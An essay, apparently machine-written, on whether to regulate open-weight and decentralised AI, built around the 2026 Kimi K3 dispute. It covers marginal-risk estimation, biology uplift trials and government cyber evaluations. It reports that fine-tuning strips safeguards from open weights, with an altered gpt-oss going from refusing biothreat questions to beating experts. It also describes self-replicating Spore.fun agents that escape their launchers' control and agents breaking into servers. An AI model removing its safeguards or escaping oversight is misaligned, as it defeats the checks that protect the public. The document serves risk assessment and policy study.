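# Governing Open and Decentralised AI: Making Systems Safe and Reliable or Restricting Their Release

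## What open and decentralised AI systems are, and what policymakers must choose between

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program makes guesses about huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the next guesses. The trained weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to use it through someone who has both.

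Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. In decentralised AI systems, many parties share the training, computing, operation or ownership, and none of them controls the whole system. Governments must decide whether to focus mainly on making open and decentralised systems safe and reliable or on restricting who may release and deploy them. This choice became the subject of an open dispute in Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on many tests.

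### Weights, fine-tuning, safeguards and agents

Kimi K3 gives a sense of scale. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, on a site where developers share model files, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A person who opens the file sees only numbers. Changing what the numbers do is much easier than reading them. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a small, chosen set of examples: a law firm's past contracts, say, or a few hundred exchanges in which the model answers questions it used to refuse. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, note that LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on in place of the full set of weights, brings this within reach of one person with a single graphics processor, and no cloud company need know of it. (K3 is far too big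 for that. Many smaller models are not.)

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights, mostly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that hosts its own model can also filter each question and answer, limit who may open an account, and have staff watch for abuse and cut people off. When it publishes the weights, only the built-in safeguards go with them, and a downloader can try to remove those by fine-tuning. Much of the argument about open models starts from this difference.

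An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps, for instance by browsing the web, sending email or spending money from an account. The software that connects them, called the harness, contains the agent's standing instructions and determines which tools the model may use. Two people can build agents that behave quite differently from the same model weights by reworking the harness for a few hours.

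Openness comes in degrees. Some developers release a model only to partners they have picked. Others offer it as a hosted service, so anyone with an account can send requests through an app or a programming interface but cannot access the weights. Others publish the weights, often under a licence. Willison reports that the licence for Moonshot's K3 requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Moonshot therefore calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". To qualify as open-source AI, a developer must also release the code and enough information about the training data, all under free terms. K3 does not qualify because of its licence and because, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* explains,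 Moonshot has not published its complete training data or every part of its training process.

A model with published weights can also be hard to run. K3 needs a large multi-processor server, so most people who use it will do so through a host, a company that runs the model for them. Willison counted seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of release, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Most of the public will therefore still use very large models through identifiable companies, although a well-funded user can run the weights without them.

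### Six layers of decentralisation

"Decentralised" is a vaguer word than "open". To clarify it, Hu and Rong, of Oxford and NYU Shanghai, distinguish six layers of an AI system and treat each as a spectrum, from one party in charge to nobody in charge. The table gives an example near each end.

| Layer | One party in charge | No party in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners | Altered copies of open models such as Alibaba's Qwen |
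| Training | A Google or Meta computing cluster | Covenant-72B, trained by mutually untrusting parties over the public internet |
| Compute | Amazon's cloud | Akash, an open market in processor time |
| Harness | ChatGPT, whose instructions and tools OpenAI sets | OpenClaw, which anyone can copy and rework |
| Identity | A business account with a named human operator | Spore.fun, whose agents create further agents |
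| Ownership | A company that can shut its own system down | Tornado Cash, a currency-mixing program (with no AI in it) |

Training a large model used to mean filling one building with processors, which gave governments a short list of buildings to watch. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, was trained by participants who did not need to trust one another. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) on a worldwide network that anyone could join. Akash is a market where anyone can buy or sell processor time, and software matches buyers with sellers without a contract between them. Some such markets also use trusted execution environments, which are sealed hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot inspect.

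Hu and Rong's extreme case is Spore.fun. Each of its agents issues a cryptocurrency token, uses the proceeds to pay for its own sealed computing, and produces offspring with slightly altered settings once the token's market value crosses a threshold. Hu and Rong report that there have been five generations and that the people who launched the system can no longer inspect the agents, seize their funds or stop them. These details come from Hu and Rong's own earlier study. Tornado Cash is a better documented case at the ownership layer. It kept running on the Ethereum blockchain after its co-founder was sentenced to prison.

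Hu and Rong conclude from these cases that a regulator can fail in two ways, by finding nobody responsible (an accountability gap) or by finding someone who cannot stop the system (an incapacitation gap). They add that partial decentralisation on several layers is enough to cause such failures. That seems too hasty as a general claim. Alibaba trained Qwen and Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-2, so each has a named developer a government could contact, though doing so might achieve little. Even Hu and Rong's account of Spore.fun mentions no decentralised training. Policymakers therefore learn little from hearing that a system is decentralised unless they also know which layer is.

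Decentralisation is also separate from openness. A system is open or closed depending on who may have the weights, whereas decentralisation concerns who controls the training or the running system. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent, as The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports. The model is open, but one company operates the service and can change it or switch it off at any time. A closed model can also be trained on many organisations' machines. In federated learning, several hospitals might each train a shared model on their own patient records and send only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator, who merges them and need never publish the result. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, do not count this as fully decentralised, because the coordinator still controls access. Sealed hardware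 could in principle make a closed model fully decentralised, by letting strangers' machines run weights that none of their owners can read.

### Reliability and safety

A system is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, even when parts of it fail or some participants cheat. It is safe if the harm it causes or enables stays within an accepted limit. Reliability and safety often go together. For example, hospital software that miscalculates one dose in a thousand is unsafe because it is unreliable.

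A reliable AI system can be unsafe if the person giving the instructions means harm. Suppose a gang uses a model to write letters in the name of its victims' banks. The model finishes every letter, gets the names and account details right, and makes the ten-thousandth letter as convincing as the first. Making it more reliable would only help the gang take more money. Conversely, a recipe assistant that keeps leaving out the salt is unreliable but needs no regulator.

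Engineers make a decentralised network reliable by copying its work across many machines, so that it survives when some of them disappear or send false results. A network that keeps running after a third of its machines fail will also keep running after the police seize a third of them. Money spent on making open and decentralised AI dependable may therefore protect against accidents but not misuse, and it can make a harmful system harder to stop.

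### Four positions

Policies towards open models fall into four broad positions.

- Prohibition: the state bans the release, the hosting or the use of a class of models.
- Conditional release: anyone may publish a model below some threshold of dangerous capability. Above it, the developer must first meet a condition, such as passing a test or obtaining a licence.
- Release with duties: nobody has to wait for approval, but developers, hosts or users must take safety measures and answer for it if they don't.
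- Leaving alone: open models get no rules of their own, and general law on fraud, hacking and the like still applies to the people who use them.

Conditional release and release with duties can look similar because both require safety work. But conditional release keeps a powerful model unpublished until someone has tested it, while under release with duties the model is already public while evidence about its safety is still missing. This difference is large because nobody can recall published weights.

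Hardly any real proposal keeps to one position. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they wanted to ban such models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is a prohibition limited by where the models are used and which country they come from. But the chairs also want more open models from outside China. The first group of recommendations in the report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the chairs complain that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model of its own.

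Labels can also mislead, since a rule framed as release with duties can work as a ban. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials considered an order in 2025 under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A host did not train the model and can hardly guarantee what its weights will do, so a cautious company would stop offering it. The order would have effectively banned the models for everyone who depends on a host, but would not have affected anyone running them on their own server.

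### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and published its weights on the 27th. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 matched leading American models on some tests and trailed them on others. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, while Fable 5 scored 53.3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers rated K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. But K3 was cheap, and American companies were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

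Within days Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that K3 had prompted officials to revive plans they had dropped the year before. Besides the order on hosts, these included putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List (which would cut off American access without a licence), an official warning against using their models, and rules under the department's powers over supply chains. Officials' public statements were narrower. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable (training K3 on Fable's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for such conduct.

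The industry responded with a letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition on economic and security grounds.

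The signatories' economic argument is that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task, put pressure on the few companies that sell the best models, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and, citing the record of open-source software, that many outside researchers will find and fix faults that a closed company would miss or hide. They ask the government to provide cheaper computing for researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique and would leave unlawful copying to targeted legal remedies.

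Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban would not address the two dangers that worry him most. The first is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it for military dominance or repression. Barring American businesses from downloading that government's models would not prevent this, and the most dangerous model might be one that it never publishes. The second is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei agrees that open models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones, but argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop the likely attackers, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate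 US businesses".

Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt from testing. In the terms above, the testing proposal is conditional release above a threshold and leaving alone below it, while the export controls are a prohibition on hardware.

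The letter and the reply both reject a ban and accept that released weights cannot be recalled. They disagree about whether wide access to a dangerous capability helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The signatories draw an analogy with software, where a defender can patch a flaw in days. Neither side presents measurements, but Amodei's proposal has the advantage that it would produce some.

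Amodei's testing proposal has two weaknesses. First, he leaves open what should happen when an open-weight model fails its test. A company can release a hosted model with a dangerous skill behind filters, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. Unless developers find protections that survive fine-tuning (Amodei cites early research in this direction), a failed test would amount to a ban on publishing that model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about his praise for models without dangerous capabilities, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Second, Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would have to cover developers such as Moonshot in Beijing. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it has the same interest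 in preventing them.

The same essay makes a case for leaving open weights alone that the letter does not. It predicts that open weights will prove unsustainable in the long run, but opposes spending political effort on restricting them now. It argues that governments react strongly once a visible harm has occurred, and that AI-assisted crime will probably cause smaller harms that serve as warnings before it causes a catastrophic one. The essay concedes that this reasoning fails if capabilities grow so fast that the first serious attack is also a very large one.

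### Who stood to gain

Nearly every participant had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observed that more capable free models bring Nvidia more customers for the chips that run them. Replit, a signatory that builds its coding service on other companies' models, gains from lower prices, its president told Forlini. OpenAI's interest is less obvious because it sells closed models. Forlini guesses that it feared a government that decides which models a company may offer, having just been through an official review of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Moonshot gives its weights away to win users but keeps a claim on large hosts through its licence.

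Anthropic sells closed models at premium prices, and cheaper open ones threaten that business. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but denied that this was his aim. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If so, OpenAI's lobbying contradicted the position it had signed. These interests are a reason to discount what companies say about their own motives, but they do not settle whether open access favours attackers. Both sides of the debate have such interests, so policymakers cannot find the right answer by looking for a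 disinterested party.

The White House chose to leave open models alone for the time being. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that open-weight models would stay outside the government's new testing framework, which is voluntary even for closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government treated Chinese models as a separate issue. By November it had taken no punitive action against their makers, and officials were discussing a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

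## Estimating how much risk an open release adds

Neither side in the dispute over Kimi K3 had measured the model's marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with the available alternatives. A model can be useful for doing harm even if releasing it adds little risk. Burglars can use crowbars, for example, but one more shop selling them hardly makes burglary easier in a town with ten hardware stores. A policymaker needs some estimate of marginal risk before deciding whether the benefits of a restriction outweigh its drawbacks.

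### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for estimating how much risk an open release adds. The method is adapted from computer security, where engineers plan a defence by listing who might attack and how. The paper applies it to two example threats: using a model to find flaws in software, and using one to make fake sexual images of real people.

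1. *Name the threat.* The analyst states who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because finding a flaw and writing malware are different jobs and a model may help more with one than the other.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* This is the harm people do without any open model. Hackers have long had automatic tools that search for flaws. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and later with a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 of them.
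3. *List the existing defences.* Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images from online platforms.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model. For images the evidence was plentiful: people without any expertise were making pictures of specific victims.
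5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* Software companies can search their own code with the same models. Image models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can contain them, although authorities can pursue people who distribute versions tailored to this abuse.
6. *State the uncertainty and the assumptions.* In the software case, the analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to good tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

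Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the software case and a considerable amount in the image case. But the software conclusion dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumptions in the sixth step. By July 2026, government testers had seen an open-weight model complete a simulated attack on a company network, so the software assessment needs to be redone.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. This does not make those studies wrong, but it explains some of the disagreement about misuse. One team would show that a language model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and another would reply that the same information is on the internet. A model's answers are little help in estimating the added risk until someone compares them with what a search engine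 finds.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. It covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. It also gives no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should publish.

### The estimate as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues leave the result in words. To compare one release with another, it helps to write it as a quantity:

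> added risk = attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success − harm averted by defenders using the same model

"Attempts" is the number of times a year that people try the attack. The change in the chance of success is the chance with the new model minus the baseline, which is the chance with whatever they would have used otherwise. The last term is easy to forget. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus had wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

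In this example, which uses invented numbers, criminals try to break into small firms' networks and demand a ransom. They make 1,000 attempts a year, 6% of attempts succeed with the new open model, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The table compares the new model with each of three baselines separately.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Extra successes a year | Extra harm | Harm averted by defenders | Added risk |
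|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | 40 | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| The last open model | 5% | 10 | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Closed models with filters | 4% | 20 | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

Defenders gain the least from an open release because most of them can already buy access to a closed model. The exceptions are firms in Hugging Face's position and firms that cannot send their data to an outside company.

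The added risk differs fourfold between the rows, although the model and the criminals are the same. The right row to use depends on the decision. An agency that can block this release but cannot remove earlier open models from people's computers should use the $3 million. A legislature that wants to know how open models have affected ransom attacks overall should use the $12 million. A developer choosing between publishing its weights and selling access behind filters should use the $9 million, though this overstates the difference because a criminal blocked by the filters could use the previous open model instead.

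The closed-model row also depends heavily on how good the filters are. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. If criminals could get past the filters often enough to succeed 6% of the time, publishing the weights would not raise their success rate, and the $1 million that defenders save would make the release a small net benefit.

Two simplifications can make the formula misleading. First, it holds the number of attempts fixed, but an easier crime may attract more criminals. If the new model raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,200, successes would rise from 50 with the last open model to 72, and the extra harm would be $11 million rather than the $5 million in the table. Second, it relies on averages, which are hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. If a decade sees five attempts at a biological attack, a model raises the chance of success by a tenth of a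 percentage point, and a success does a trillion dollars of harm, the expected loss is $5 billion, yet no experiment of affordable size could detect such a small change in the chance of success. Analysts can hope to fill in the formula from records for crimes as common as fraud, but for biological attacks it is mostly useful for seeing which guess affects the result most.

### Many small increases

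The $3 million figure is the right answer to the agency's question, but an agency that asks only that question can approve a large increase in harm through a series of small ones. Suppose it approves any open model that adds less than $5 million a year over the last one. The new model is the fourth in a series, and each has raised the criminals' chance of success by one percentage point, starting from the 2% they managed with internet search. Each added $3 million a year, so the agency approved all four, and it will approve the next six if they add the same amount. After the tenth model, 12% of attempts succeed, which means 120 successful attacks a year instead of 20. The extra harm is $50 million a year, of which defenders avert $20 million, leaving $30 million. The agency would have refused a single model that added that much, but it never assessed the total.

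The main objection to marginal risk as a test for release is that the baseline changes with each new model. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 after comparing it with existing models and finding that it added little risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that such a comparison is "based on a moving target" and that OpenAI made it without outside oversight. They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each of these models then became part of the baseline for the next developer. OpenAI's own testers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), caution in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump, and that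 developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

One solution is for the agency to compare every model with the tools people had on a fixed date, and limit the total increase in risk since then. In the example, with internet search as the baseline and a limit of $20 million, the agency would allow the first six models and block the seventh. This would be hard to do in practice after a few years, because testers would have to find people who still work the old way, and the comparison would become increasingly artificial.

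The developer or the state can avoid this by setting an absolute limit, a level of ability that no open model may reach, whatever others have published. OpenAI's internal framework has such a level for biology, called High, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a longer report by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a similar system of tiers, in which more capable models face stricter conditions and openness depends on demonstrated safety rather than precedent.

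An absolute limit also has a drawback. Once somebody has published a model above it, refusing the next one prevents only the small risk that model would add, and the refused developer will reasonably complain that it is being penalised for its rivals' releases. The two measures should therefore be used together. An absolute limit, set well before open models come near it, determines when a release needs a decision on whether to allow it. The marginal estimate then indicates how much harm a refusal would prevent.

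### Testing the copy an attacker would use

To estimate the change in the chance of success, an evaluator must decide which version of the model to test. The released version is a sensible choice for a closed model, which users can try to trick but cannot change, but a poor one for an open model, whose safeguards users can weaken or remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), an interview with the leader of the American research institute's work on AI and biology, describes removing the safeguards from several capable open models as trivial and cheap.

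OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how large the difference between a released model and an altered copy can be. One test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered copy scored above the experts. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have reported perfect safety on this test, even though a downloader could have altered the model to answer the questions.

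Wallace and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker could make. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could modify such a model but not train one from scratch. They made copies of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Testing these copies measures both the abilities that refusals had hidden and those that an attacker could add, which a test of the released model would miss.

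Extra training made a difference in biology. The copy trained for biology did slightly worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On these, the copy roughly equalled o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model of the time. Without the extra training, gpt-oss had an open rival at or near its level on most of the tests.

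Altering the model did little to improve its hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking problems, so refusals weren't hiding any ability, and extra training improved its scores slightly at best. Every version scored below o3. In the simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, all the models failed completely unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

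OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk and released it. The testers altered only their own model and compared it with rivals in their original state, a cautious choice that probably exaggerated its lead over other open models. But they also used little training data and simple supporting software, which may have led them to underestimate the risk, and they admit that a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The margin was also thin, as OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the tests, the reference models and the pass mark.

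Even so, few developers have done as much. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices that they consider proportionate to the risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

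A successful biological attack requires much more than the knowledge a model shows by scoring highly on a biology test. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and RAND points out that there are obstacles at every stage. To better estimate how much a model changes the chance of success, researchers would need to observe people attempting laboratory work with and without it.

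Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, on a larger scale than anyone before. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random. 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus, but the same skills apply to dangerous ones. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group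 a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the formula's terms, the best estimate of the change in the chance of success is slightly negative.

That estimate is very uncertain. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The statistical range includes both AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI and AI raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, they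 had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The smaller steps are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Completion was also higher in the AI group at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, a modest benefit fits the evidence better than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these people and models.

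Written tests had suggested a larger effect than the laboratory trial found. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped design the trial. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to fix laboratory experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet and, on some tasks, better than experts. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced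 that it would have helped them.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skilled hands and eyes, which even a better text model could not supply. Another is that the models made mistakes. They often proposed wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials in the assembly task. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can reduce such errors, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which may make fewer of them. It is also weak evidence about users who have had another year's practice at getting useful answers.

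Hong and colleagues say their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate. They tested standard models that nobody had modified to be better at dangerous biology. They studied novices, so the result does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. They also supplied a working laboratory and materials and let participants attempt the tasks separately, which made the work easier for both groups than a real attempt would be. The comparison group had internet search but no model. A government deciding on the next open model would want to know how much risk it adds beyond that of the open models people already have. Measuring that would require giving the comparison group an older open model as well.

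### Government tests of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a computer can simulate the target. Government evaluators have also published their clearest comparisons on hacking. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. It contains the numbers behind the verdict that K3 was well below the frontier.

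One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

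The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps are harder and take longer, so the averages are only a rough comparison. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and got it into the network first.

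These figures compare K3 with two of the three baselines. K3 was clearly more capable than the last open model and much less capable than the closed ones. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, so the second comparison does not show that the release added nothing. Criminals who can evade those safeguards already have better tools and gain nothing from K3, but it is a real improvement for those who cannot and were previously limited to something like GLM-5.2. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks. The assessment does not address how many criminals belong to each group, and neither test's results can be converted into a change in the chance of success against a defended network.

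The other recent evaluation is useful mainly as a warning about relying on developers' own figures. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about level with closed models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model on benchmarks chosen before seeing any results, including some that are not public, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's figures made the model look more capable than it was, which would lead a regulator to overestimate the risk. A developer that wanted to avoid a restriction would instead have an incentive to make its model look less capable.

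GPT-5 is also the strongest OpenAI model that participants in the laboratory trial used, and they had it only for the last two weeks. By CAISI's measure, people could download a model of about the same general ability by the spring of 2026. The trial may therefore be a rough guide to how much V4 would help a novice, although CAISI's science tests used written problems rather than laboratory work.

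Even independent testers can underestimate an open model. The AI Security Institute said its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro might slightly understate the models' abilities because it had not tuned them for the tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). Neither the K3 assessment nor CAISI's report on V4 gives results for an altered copy. The missing results may not matter much for K3's hacking abilities, since the model was already cooperating and OpenAI had gained little by training gpt-oss further in that field. In biology, however, altering gpt-oss had raised its score from zero to above that of the experts, and the joint assessment of K3 did not cover biology.

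## Deciding whether a restriction on release or deployment would work

A restriction aimed at a serious risk can still prevent very little harm. In the ransom example, blocking the new model was worth $3 million a year because it averted $5 million of extra harm and cost defenders $2 million, assuming that no criminals got hold of the model anyway. If half of them did, the block would avert only $2.5 million of harm and still cost defenders $2 million, so the net benefit would fall to $500,000. Policymakers therefore need to know who would obey a rule and how much harm those people could prevent.

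### Four conditions and two gaps

Hu and Rong point out that licences, safety audits and prison sentences all work in the same way, with an authority telling somebody what to do and expecting compliance. They list four conditions for this.

1. *Identifiability.* There is a person or organisation that the authority can instruct.
2. *Detectability.* The authority can find out whether that party complied.
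3. *Jurisdiction.* The authority has legal power over that party.
4. *Responsiveness.* The party can understand the rule and change its conduct, and the change affects what the AI system does.

People who can't be identified are hard to hold accountable. Suppose someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and publishes the copy under a pseudonym, and a stranger then runs it on a computing market that doesn't require users to give their names. A victim would have no identifiable person to sue. Courts have experimented with serving legal papers on anonymous cryptocurrency users by sending a digital token to their accounts, but this doesn't reveal who owns the accounts.

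An incapacitation gap exists when the authority can find the responsible party but that party cannot change the running system. Hu and Rong illustrate this with programs on blockchains, but ordinary open releases produce it too. For example, Moonshot is publicly known as the publisher of Kimi K3. If the Chinese government ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, the company could take down its own copy but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

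The other two conditions, detection and jurisdiction, can also fail. Sealed hardware prevents detection by hiding what a machine is running, even from its owner. A banned activity can also move to more permissive countries, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.

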